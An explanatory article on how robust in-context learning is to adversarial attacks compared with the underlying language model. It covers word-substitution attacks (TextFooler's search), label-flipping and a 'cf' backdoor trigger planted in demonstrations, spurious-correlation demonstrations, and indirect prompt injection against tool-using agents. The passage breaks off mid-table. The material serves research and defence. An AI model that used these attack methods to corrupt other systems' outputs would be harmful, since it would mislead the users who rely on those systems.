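# Adversarial robustness of in-context learning compared with the robustness of the underlying language model

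## What are in-context learning and adversarial robustness?

In-context learning means giving a language model a few worked examples of a task in its prompt (the text it reads) so that it can handle a new case of the same task. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail.

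The two subjects have separate histories. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts attacks on spam filters in 2004 among the early cases of adversarial input, and dates an effective method for fooling neural networks to 2013. In that older work, the attacker changed a model's single input. A prompt for in-context learning has at least two parts an attacker could change, the examples and the question. If the model withstands an attack, the reason could be its weights, the examples or both. Comparing the robustness of in-context learning with that of the underlying model means trying to separate the effect of the examples from that of the weights.

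### The parts of a prompt

The term "in-context learning" became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. An in-context learning prompt for judging film reviews might look like this.

| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether each film review is positive or negative. |
| Demonstration 1 | Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. Sentiment: positive |
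| Demonstration 2 | Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative |
| Demonstration 3 | Review: Slow to start, but the ending is superb. Sentiment: positive |
| Query | Review: A foolish plot and wooden acting. Sentiment: |

The model receives the right-hand column as one continuous text. A demonstration is an input with its answer, and the query is an input that the model has to answer. The recurring words "Review:" and "Sentiment:" form the template.

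Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define the prediction as the candidate answer that scores highest given everything in the prompt. Write $I$ for the instruction, $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$ for the $k$ demonstrations, $x$ for the query, $Y$ for the set of allowed answers and $\theta$ for the weights. Then

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p_\theta\big(y \mid I, (x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k), x\big).$$

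In the example, $k = 3$ and $Y$ contains two words. The model gives every possible next word a probability. If "negative" gets 0.7, "positive" gets 0.2, and the rest goes to words outside $Y$, the prediction is "negative". An attacker therefore only has to make the right answer less probable than the other word in $Y$.

Everything to the right of the bar in the formula can change from one use of the model to the next, while $\theta$ stays the same. Fine-tuning instead changes $\theta$ to new weights $\theta'$ by training the model further on examples of the task, after which it can answer from the query alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, whereas a GPT-3 prompt had room for 10 to 100. The paper also established terms still in common use, in which the number of "shots" is the number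 of demonstrations in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, using the same weights each time.

The GPT-3 paper deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, describing in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from the original training. If that is mostly right, much of the robustness should probably come from the model's weights, as the knowledge does. But Dong and colleagues still call the mechanism unclear.

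### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a human would still give the original answer and the model gives a different one. For images the alteration can be a faint change in the pixels that no viewer notices. Text has no equivalent of a faint change, since swapping even one letter is visible, so researchers ask for the meaning to survive instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote this as two conditions on a model $F$, an original text $X$ and an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$:

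$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a similarity score that a program computes and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity allowed. They added three requirements that only people can check: human readers should still give the same answer, judge the meaning to be the same and find the text natural and grammatical.

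Researchers usually sort the alterations by size. Applied to the query above, harmless illustrations would be:

| Level | Altered query |
|---|---|
| Character | A fo01ish plot and wooden acting. |
| Word | A silly plot and wooden acting. |
| Sentence | A foolish plot and wooden acting, and true is true. |

The "fo01ish" spelling and the empty phrase "and true is true" both come from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that collects the output of 14 attack methods. Such an edit is an adversarial example only if it changes a particular model's answer.

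TextFooler, a program by Jin and colleagues, searches for word replacements that change a model's answer. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. It then takes the most influential word, gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, and discards those that belong to a different part of speech or pull the sentence below the similarity limit. If a remaining candidate changes the answer, the search ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the one that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word. It needs only the model's confidence scores, not its weights. Against BERT, a language model of that period that Jin and colleagues had fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, the search cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while replacing 6.1% of the words on average.

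A similarity score is a poor substitute for human judgment, though. If a program changes "a foolish plot" to "a playful plot" and the model switches to "positive", the model may well be right. Wang, Xu and colleagues had five people label each altered text and found that only about 10% of the automatically generated ones got at least four votes for the original answer. The rest had changed the meaning or misled the people too. Many experiments skip this check, which can make a model look less robust than it is.

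Newer models still have this problem. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4o to disguise mathematics problems as coding tasks, then asked other models to sort the requests by type. GPT-5-Nano was right 93% of the time when only the vocabulary had changed, 64% when the structure had changed too, and 34% when the genre had also changed. The paper had used GPT-5-Nano to check that the levels rose in difficulty, so the decline is partly a result of the test's design, and rewriting a problem in another genre is not a small change. Still, the model misclassified most problems at the hardest level, even though they were meant to remain recognisable to a human reader as mathematics.

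### Attacks, shifts and sensitivity

Typos and other small changes to a prompt can be accidental or chosen by an attacker, and experiments on the two measure different things. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study the accidental kind in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They gave models of seven to eight billion weights 200 random variants of each test example, with keyboard typos, invisible characters, stray markup or a different layout. Average accuracy is the natural measure for random variants, but the worst case matters when there is an attacker. If a model answers 190 of the 200 variants of a query correctly, its average accuracy on that query is 95%, but an attacker who can try all 200 will still find one that makes it fail.

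The kind of robustness an experiment measures therefore depends on how its edits were chosen, not on their form. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built 4,788 adversarial prompts to resemble the typos and synonyms that ordinary users produce. A user could have written any of these prompts by accident, but they count as attacks because they were selected to make models fail.

A model's accuracy can also depend on which demonstrations it is given, even when no one is attacking it. Dong and colleagues compared three automatic methods for choosing demonstrations. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 51.0% to 86.7% depending on the method. The accuracy of Llama 3, a newer model, ranged only from 88.9% to 90.3%.

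In a distribution shift, the population of inputs and answers differs from the one the model trained on, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given reviews of medical devices. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write this as $P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$ in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*. An attack instead edits a particular input, changing the pair $(X, Y)$ to $(X + \delta, Y)$, where $\delta$ is the edit and the correct answer $Y$ stays the same.

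The categories overlap. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) describe models that treat words such as "no" and "never" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. This shortcut fails on unfamiliar data, and an attacker can exploit it. Kumar and Mishra also criticize the field's lack of standard definitions, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

### Measuring an attack

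Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers before the attack, and attacked accuracy is the share after it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, compute it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{attacked accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

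Take 100 queries, a clean accuracy of 80% and an attacked accuracy of 20%. The model had 80 answers right and keeps 20, so the attack turned 60 of the 80, and the success rate is 60/80 = 75%. (The formula matches the definition as long as the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

The denominator causes trouble. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked the demonstrations given to LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on SST-2:

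| Demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 40.2% | 56.4% |

Under attack, the model answered as many queries correctly with eight demonstrations as with one. The eight-shot prompt looks clearly less robust by success rate because its clean accuracy was higher, which gave the model more correct answers to lose. Success rate can also fall when the model answers no more queries correctly under attack. If attacked accuracy stays at 20% while clean accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, the success rate falls from 75% to 60%. Anyone comparing prompts with different numbers of demonstrations therefore needs both clean and attacked accuracy.

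These figures are hard to interpret without the attack budget, the limit on what the attacker may change. An attacker who could rewrite the whole review could reverse its meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, while Wang, Liu and colleagues required each altered demonstration to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. A per-demonstration limit allows more total alteration as the number of demonstrations grows, so the attacks in the table's two rows are not quite equivalent. The number of attempts also matters. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per IMDB review.

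Attacked accuracy also depends on how strong the attack is. If a weak search finds no damaging edit, one may still exist, and NIST notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence puts attacked examples into training. At each step a program searches for an edit that fools the current model, pairs the edited input with its correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In symbols, training looks for

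$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta), y\big) \Big],$$

where $L$ measures the error of the model $f_\theta$ and $\Delta$ is the set of edits within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's search and the outer minimum is the training. According to NIST, stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models, but usually at some cost in clean accuracy, and the repeated searches are expensive. Yu and colleagues consider the method too costly for large language models in many settings and look for defences that leave the weights alone.

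### What in-context learning adds to attack

Conventional machine learning faces two main kinds of attack. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and evasion alters an input after training has ended. Evasion is the more practical of the two against large pre-trained models, according to *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026). In-context learning blurs this distinction because demonstrations act as training data but are part of the input. An attacker can therefore corrupt the examples from which the model learns its task without tampering with its original training. Label flipping, which swaps correct answers for wrong ones, only requires changing "negative" to "positive" in the second demonstration above.

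Those examples may come from other people, as when a company takes them from customer reviews, support tickets or a public dataset. In retrieval-based in-context learning, software picks the stored examples most similar to each query, and it's possible that nobody has read the ones it picks. NIST describes the same exposure in applications that fill the prompt from documents and web pages while they run, where anyone who can edit those sources can change the model's input. Because one set of demonstrations can precede many different queries, a single corrupted set can affect the answers to queries that the attacker never sees.

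## Can the two kinds of robustness be told apart?

Let $f_\theta(D, x)$ be the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the query $x$, given the demonstrations $D$ and a fixed instruction and template. A zero-shot prompt has $D = \varnothing$. An attacker can change $D$ or $x$, but not $\theta$.

### Three accuracies under attack

Let $B(x)$ be all the altered versions of a query that the attack budget allows, and $B(D)$ all the allowed alterations of a set of demonstrations. There are then three worst-case accuracies to keep apart:

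$$R_0(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(\varnothing, x') = y\} \Big]$$

$$R_Q(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(D, x') = y\} \Big]$$

$$R_D(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{D' \in B(D)} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(D', x) = y\} \Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the minimum is 0 if any allowed edit makes the model answer wrongly. Averaging over queries gives the share that the model answers correctly under every allowed edit. $R_0$ is this share when the query is attacked and there are no demonstrations, $R_Q$ when the query is attacked and the demonstrations are clean, and $R_D$ when the query is clean and the demonstrations are attacked.

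$R_0$ is $R_Q$ with an empty $D$, so the two are the same measurement taken with different prompts. $R_D$ has no useful zero-shot version, because without demonstrations there is nothing to alter and it reduces to clean accuracy.

The definition of $R_D$ also assumes a strong attacker, who can pick a new corrupted set for every query. An attacker who plants one fixed set in advance can do less damage. Suppose there are ten queries and ten possible corrupted sets, and each set makes the model get just one query wrong, a different one for each set. The strong attacker can lower accuracy to 0%, while the attacker with one fixed set can only lower it to 90%.

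### What "model-level" can mean

$R_0$ is the simplest candidate for measuring the model's own robustness because it uses no demonstrations. However, it could still change with the wording of the zero-shot prompt.

That is a reason to average over many prompts instead. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, do this for harmless changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. For each model they split the variation in correctness into two parts:

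$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ comes from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ from the model's answer to the same question changing between right and wrong as the wording changes. A model's brittleness is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as a fraction of the total, and it reached about half for some models. These wording changes are not attacks, and an adversarial counterpart would average $R_Q(\theta, D)$ over many sets of demonstrations.

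Averages like this can hide how a model's robustness varies with the kind of change. The worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 9.3, but padding the prompt with stray characters lowered Claude's by 1.9 and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Across all their comparisons, Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of models 63% of the time.

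A third usage treats robustness as something that training puts into the model. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that robustness is tied to a model's intrinsic capacity. They prove an upper limit on the error under attack for a very simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models). One term in this limit shrinks as capacity grows, but another shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, so even here the limit depends on more than the weights. Their attacker also shifts the task itself, and the demonstrations accurately reflect the shifted task, so the attack is neither a query attack nor a demonstration attack as defined above.

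A model's capacity may explain its robustness score, but capacity is not itself a measure of robustness. It makes sense to use "model-level robustness" only for the zero-shot score or the average score over prompts, and to treat training as a possible cause of both.

### The arguments for and against separation

The argument against separating the two is that in-context learning is itself an ability of the weights. The demonstrations are only text, and $\theta$ determines everything the model does with them. For any fixed $D$, $f_\theta(D, \cdot)$ is a classifier that the model can implement, so every robustness result is a result about the model.

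Training influences how much weight a model gives to each part of the prompt. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) studies transformers trained on many small tasks, each with a description that was sometimes irrelevant. The more often descriptions had been relevant in training, the more the models relied on them when given no demonstrations, even when the test descriptions were more or less reliable than those in training.

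One argument for separating the two kinds of robustness is that the same weights score differently under different prompts. When Yu and colleagues changed only how they chose demonstrations for LLaMA-2-7B, query attacks became less successful on average and demonstration attacks became more successful. A single robustness score for the model can't describe both changes. In practice, deleting the demonstrations also removes one way to attack the model without changing its weights.

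Demonstrations can also override other parts of the prompt. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, three language models with reasoning switched on relied less on a description when the demonstrations contradicted it.

The argument against separation seems right that no prompt is robust by itself. Demonstrations that protect one model still have to be tested on the next. But it doesn't follow that one measurement per model is enough. Robustness with demonstrations can be a property of the model and still not be predictable from its robustness without them, just as a car's braking distance on ice can't be inferred from its braking distance on a dry road.

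The argument for separation has a gap of its own. Different scores under different prompts show that $R_0$, $R_Q$ and $R_D$ are different quantities. They don't show that a score splits into a part due to the model and a part due to the demonstrations. For query attacks, that would require something like

$$R_Q(\theta, D) = a(\theta) + b(D),$$

where a given set of demonstrations adds the same amount $b(D)$ in every model. Whether this holds, even roughly, is a question for experiment.

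### A crossed experiment

The experiment would test several models, each with the same set of prompts. These should include a zero-shot prompt and several demonstration sets, because any single set might be unusually good or bad. The attack should have the same budget and start afresh for every combination of model and prompt. Reusing edits that worked against one model would make the others look more robust than they are, since such edits don't always transfer.

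Here is a hypothetical result for two models under query attack:

| Attacked accuracy (hypothetical) | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

The demonstrations raise model A from 50% to 60% and model B from 40% to 60%, so the gain in robustness depends on the model as well as the prompt. Which model is more robust also depends on the prompt, since A is ahead without demonstrations but level with B when both have them. Statisticians call this an interaction. Changing the scale (to odds, say) can't remove it here, because both models finish at 60% and the gains would be equal only on a scale that treated 40% and 50% as the same starting point.

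It's still unclear what the demonstrations improved. Suppose they raised clean accuracy from 80% to 90% in model A and from 70% to 90% in model B. Then the attack lowers accuracy by 30 points in both models, with or without demonstrations. The demonstrations would have made both models better at the task without reducing the damage from the attack.

The experiment would also have to be fairly large. With 200 separate queries in each cell, the standard error on the difference between the two gains is about 7 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 it falls to about 3. (Using the same queries in every cell usually helps.)

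Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out the statistics for designs of this kind. Leaving out some terms, the model for the result on item $i$ with prompt $v$ and model $m$ is

$$Y_{ivm} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \lambda_m + (\phi\lambda)_{vm} + \epsilon_{ivm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ the effect of the item, $\phi_v$ the effect of the prompt, $\lambda_m$ the effect of the model and $\epsilon_{ivm}$ the remaining noise. Whether the prompt and model effects can be separated depends on $(\phi\lambda)_{vm}$, the extra effect of a particular prompt on a particular model. If this term is close to zero, the two effects add.

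The effect of a prompt's wording sometimes depends on the model. In one application, Messing had three language models judge whether other models' answers were safe. Wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. Based on the average effect alone, wording would have seemed hardly to matter.

The share of variance due to prompts also depends on the outcome measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, but only 4% of the variance in fluency. The share found for clean accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to the share for attacked accuracy. The same study attributes 10% to 34% of the variance to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt, which is a good reason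 to repeat each cell.

Attack experiments have filled in parts of such a table. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) test nine models as the component that chooses software tools, keeping the surrounding software the same. Attacks succeeded in 64.4% of trials on average. This compares the models cleanly but fills only one column of the table, and the ranking could change in a different setting. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) varies both models and prompts. It reports that adding general demonstrations to one defensive prompt raised one model's rate of safe answers by 4.7 points and lowered another's by 21.2.

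### Models that ignore their demonstrations

The main trap in measuring $R_D$ is a model that pays no attention to its demonstrations. If $f_\theta(D, x) = f_\theta(\varnothing, x)$ for every $D$, no change to the demonstrations can alter an answer. The attack success rate is zero and the model looks perfectly robust, but only because it isn't learning from the prompt at all. (Brittleness scores have a similar weakness. A model that answers "C" to every multiple-choice question gets a brittleness of zero.)

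Some real models come close to this. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models mathematics problems, with worked solutions to other problems as demonstrations. They ruined the demonstrations by shuffling the words or replacing half or all of them with "XXX". In most settings accuracy hardly changed, and zero-shot prompts generally did at least as well as clean demonstrations. Older models such as LLaMA-2-7B benefited from the demonstrations. A demonstration attack on the Qwen models might therefore well fail for reasons unrelated to resisting manipulation, but a plausible wrong solution could have more influence than a string of X's.

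A test of demonstration attacks should therefore also show that clean demonstrations improve accuracy over zero-shot prompting. Grading errors can distort this comparison. In one set of mathematics tests, the zero-shot prompt told the models to put the final answer in a box, but common grading software took the last number in the output and so marked some correct answers wrong. Demonstrations raised scores by helping the models produce answers in a form the software could read, not by improving their mathematics. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the grading, zero-shot prompting scored higher than prompting with demonstrations.

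Checking whether clean demonstrations improve a model's performance matters most when the model withstands the attack. If corrupted demonstrations change its answers, the model is using them, even if clean ones brought no improvement because it could already do the task. An improvement doesn't prove that the model uses every part of a demonstration, though. It might learn which answers are allowed but ignore which answer goes with which input, and then flipping the labels would have no effect. A stricter test would use a task that the model can't do without the labels, such as sorting reviews into two categories with meaningless names.

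Zhang, Zhang and Liu encountered the same issue in a different way. In experiments on 21 pretrained models, they found that a model had to be able to learn in context to be robust.

### DecodingTrust and later benchmarks

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark that attacked the same models in both places. It mainly tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest, but its design is still instructive.

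Wang, Chen and colleagues tested attacked queries using zero-shot prompts and the edited texts from Adversarial GLUE. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.6% on clean texts to 78.2%, and GPT-3.5's from 79.1% to 67.4%. Those edits came from attacks on older models. When the researchers generated new edits against Alpaca-7B, a small open model, accuracy was 55.6% for GPT-4 and 49.2% for GPT-3.5. Warning the models to expect typos and swapped synonyms made little difference on the original benchmark.

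For misleading demonstrations there were three tests:

- **Counterfactuals.** The prompt included a near-copy of the query whose correct answer was different. This was meant to tempt the model into repeating the wrong answer, but it usually helped or made no difference. On one grammar task GPT-3.5 went from 52% with ordinary demonstrations to 84% with the near-copy added.
- **Spurious correlations.** The researchers chose demonstrations in which a grammatical pattern always went with the same answer. With one such pattern, GPT-4 gave almost the same answer to everything and scored 51%, against 58% zero-shot. GPT-3.5 improved from 59% to 78% with the same kind of demonstrations.
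- **Backdoors.** The researchers took 16 negative film reviews, inserted the meaningless word "cf" into eight of them and relabelled those eight as positive. GPT-4 then gave the attacker's answer for 89% of new reviews containing "cf", compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was still 95% accurate on clean reviews.

The combined scores, where higher means more robust, were:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
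|---|---|---|
| Attacked queries | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Misleading demonstrations, overall | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Counterfactuals | 82.7 | 91.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| Backdoors | 78.3 | 51.2 |

GPT-4 was more robust than GPT-3.5 to attacked queries but less robust to misleading demonstrations. (Wang, Chen and colleagues write that GPT-4 was best on both, but their table contradicts this.) GPT-3.5's advantage on demonstrations comes entirely from the backdoors. Wang, Chen and colleagues think GPT-4 was weaker there because it is better at following patterns and instructions, so GPT-3.5 may have looked safer partly because it learned less from its demonstrations.

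Vicuna-7B, a small open model, is a more extreme case, with the best backdoor score of the eight models compared (82.2) and the worst counterfactual score (27.9). Four of the six counterfactual tasks were yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would have scored higher. The backdoor test counts an answer as a failure only if it matches the attacker's target, so a model that produces nonsense also passes. Vicuna's high backdoor score is therefore poor evidence that it could resist a backdoor while doing the task properly.

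*DecodingTrust* also doesn't run a crossed experiment. It has no test of standard query attacks with clean demonstrations, so it can't compare $R_0$ with $R_Q$, and its tests of queries and demonstrations mostly use different tasks. The backdoor attacker has to put "cf" in the query as well as in the demonstrations, so the backdoor score doesn't measure $R_D$ alone. In the other two tests every label is correct, so they measure the effect of carefully chosen examples rather than corrupted ones.

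The closest recent counterpart is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, by some of the same researchers (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tests AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as email and payment services. It separates direct attacks, in which the user makes the malicious request, from indirect ones, in which a third party hides instructions in something the agent reads or uses. Indirect attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's ADK framework (55.7%), and direct attacks against OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.6%). The most vulnerable system again depends on whether the attack comes from the user or a third party, but none of these tests corrupts a set of demonstrations. And because the paper compares whole agents, a poor score could be due to the model or to the software around it.

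## Do demonstrations help when the query is attacked?

Clean demonstrations usually raise a model's accuracy on attacked queries. But much of the gain also appears on unaltered queries, which suggests that the demonstrations mainly make the model better at the task. Most of the evidence comes from outdated models, such as Codex and GPT-3.5.

### How a word-substitution attack searches

TextFooler, the search program described earlier, attacks one query at a time. Suppose a model gives "negative" a score of 0.90 for the review "A foolish plot and wooden acting." The program begins by ranking the words. Jin and colleagues define the importance of a word $w$ in a text $X$ as

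$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the model's score for the right answer $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If the score falls to 0.60 without "wooden" and to 0.75 without "foolish", their importances are 0.30 and 0.15, so the program starts with "wooden". (If deleting a word already changes the answer, the program adds the rise in the wrong answer's score.) It skips words such as "the" and "and", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

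The program then tries near-synonyms of "wooden". If several of them change the answer, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. If none does, it moves on to "foolish". The attack fails if there are no words left to try.

All these scores depend on the prompt. Adding demonstrations before the query may change how the same model ranks the words and help it withstand a replacement that fooled it zero-shot. But most of the experiments below reuse the same altered queries instead of running a new search for each set of demonstrations, so their attacked accuracy is only an upper bound on $R_Q$.

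The similarity check is a poor guide to whether the meaning has survived. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge individual replacements made by four attack programs. For TextFooler, only 24% of the replacements shown in context got an average rating of at least "somewhat agree" that the meaning had survived. An attack usually replaces several words, and each replacement has to be acceptable, so at 24% each, two replacements would both pass about 6% of the time. Hauser and colleagues estimated in this way that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT changed the meaning, though the estimate treats replacements as independent, which isn't quite true. Demonstrations could therefore look worse than they are, because a model that has learned the task well may answer the altered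 text correctly and the test will count that as a failure.

### Adding more demonstrations

Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed test of how the number of demonstrations affects robustness, in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, questions to turn into database queries, a task called semantic parsing. One question from their GeoQuery test set is "what can you tell me about the population of missouri". They altered the questions in seven ways, including typos, swapped words, full paraphrases and distracting phrases such as "who is who" at the end. Human experts then selected altered versions that kept the original meaning.

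The table shows Codex's accuracy on GeoQuery, with attacked accuracy averaged over the seven kinds of alteration.

| Demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1% | 41.4% | 15.7 points |
| 5 | 66.5% | 53.4% | 13.1 points |
| 10 | 74.4% | 56.8% | 17.6 points |
| 20 | 79.7% | 60.4% | 19.2 points |
| 50 | 84.6% | 66.6% | 18.0 points |

Fifty demonstrations raised Codex's accuracy on attacked queries by 25 points, which is a large practical benefit. But they raised its clean accuracy by 27 points, so the alterations lowered accuracy by about 2 points more than they did zero-shot. The attack success rate, by the formula given earlier, fell from 27% with no demonstrations to 21% with 50. It was already 20% with five, however, so the other 45 did not reduce it further.

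Zhuo and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations improve robustness. They report that "robust accuracy", the share of initially correct answers that stay correct when the question is altered, rises from 75.7% with five demonstrations to 83.2% with 50. The 83.2% figure doesn't fit the table. With 50 demonstrations, Codex answered 84.6% of clean questions correctly, so a robust accuracy of 83.2% would mean it answered at least 70.4% of the altered questions correctly, but it answered only 66.6%. If the accuracies in the table are right, robust accuracy with 50 demonstrations was at most 78.7%, an improvement of at most three points.

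On Scholar, a harder set of questions about research papers, ten demonstrations instead raised the attack success rate from 30% to 37%, because attacked accuracy rose proportionally less (from 8.6% to 25.4%) than clean accuracy (from 12.2% to 40.3%).

*RoCoIns* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger benefit. With four to six demonstrations, the average attack success rate fell from 36.8% to 20.0% for text-davinci-003 and from 34.7% to 20.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo, both OpenAI models. It's hard to say how much of this is robustness, because five of the eight zero-shot figures behind each average come from another team's study, and there is no zero-shot clean accuracy to compare them with. One of the other three test sets reverses the sentiment that the model is asked about, which changes the correct answer, so it tests careful reading and is not an attack in the sense used here.

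### Attacked examples as demonstrations

Training on attacked examples makes models more robust, but Zhuo and colleagues give two reasons why putting such examples in the prompt may not work as well. A prompt has room for only a limited number of examples, and in-context learning doesn't update the weights, so nothing optimises the model to rely on features that survive an attack. *RoCoIns*, by contrast, builds on some theoretical work that treats in-context learning as an implicit form of fine-tuning. On that view, a mixture of clean and attacked demonstrations might act as implicit adversarial training.

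On GeoQuery, Zhuo and colleagues added altered copies of the demonstrations to prompts that had ten clean ones. Robust accuracy rose from 77.3% to at most 78.5%, depending on the kind of alteration. Using the same space for ten more clean demonstrations gave 78.7%, and higher clean accuracy (79.7%, against at most 75.5%). On Scholar, paraphrased copies gave slightly higher robust accuracy than extra clean examples (56.6% against 56.0%) but lower clean accuracy (35.9% against 40.3%). The problem with the robust accuracy figures calls for some caution, but there is little sign that altered copies are a better use of the space than new clean examples, which bring more varied language.

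*RoCoIns* replaces some clean demonstrations with attacked ones, keeping the total number the same. It also rewrites the instruction as a Python class with comments and named functions, which the model reads as text without running it. The results below all use demonstrations and are averaged over eight test sets.

| Model and prompt | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, ordinary language | 86.8% | 72.1% |
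| text-davinci-003, code style | 87.3% | 75.8% |
| text-davinci-003, code style with mixed examples | not reported | 77.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, ordinary language | 85.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, code style | 86.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, code style with mixed examples | not reported | 76.1% |

The code style raised attacked accuracy by about four points and clean accuracy by half a point, so almost all of the gain is in robustness. But this gain comes from how the prompt is written rather than from having demonstrations. Mixing in attacked examples added another 1.4 points for each model. Without the clean accuracies, we can't tell whether the models became more robust or just better at the task in general.

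Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacked demonstrations help models recognise particular tricks, such as misspellings and substituted words. If so, the benefit may not extend to an attacker who uses a different trick. (Yu and colleagues' DARD defence also uses attacked examples, but retrieves them to suit each query.)

### Explanations and the choice of examples

A demonstration can also include the reason for its answer. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight ordinary demonstrations with eight that included short explanations written by GPT-3.5. In the second condition, the models also had to write an explanation for each new answer, so the two conditions differ in how the model answers as well as in what it reads.

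The eight adversarial datasets contain test items meant to defeat the shortcuts that models tend to learn. Some are edited versions of ordinary items. Seven of the datasets test natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the model must decide whether "One of them supported her" follows from "None of them supported her". In the eighth dataset, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

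Explanations raised accuracy on the eight datasets by an average of 6.5 points across five models, with gains ranging from 3.5 points for Llama 2 to 10.0 for GPT-3.5. The next table compares the seven inference datasets with SNLI, an ordinary inference test. Each cell gives the result without explanations, then with them.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
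| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 61.8% | 45.1% → 53.4% | 14.7 → 8.4 |
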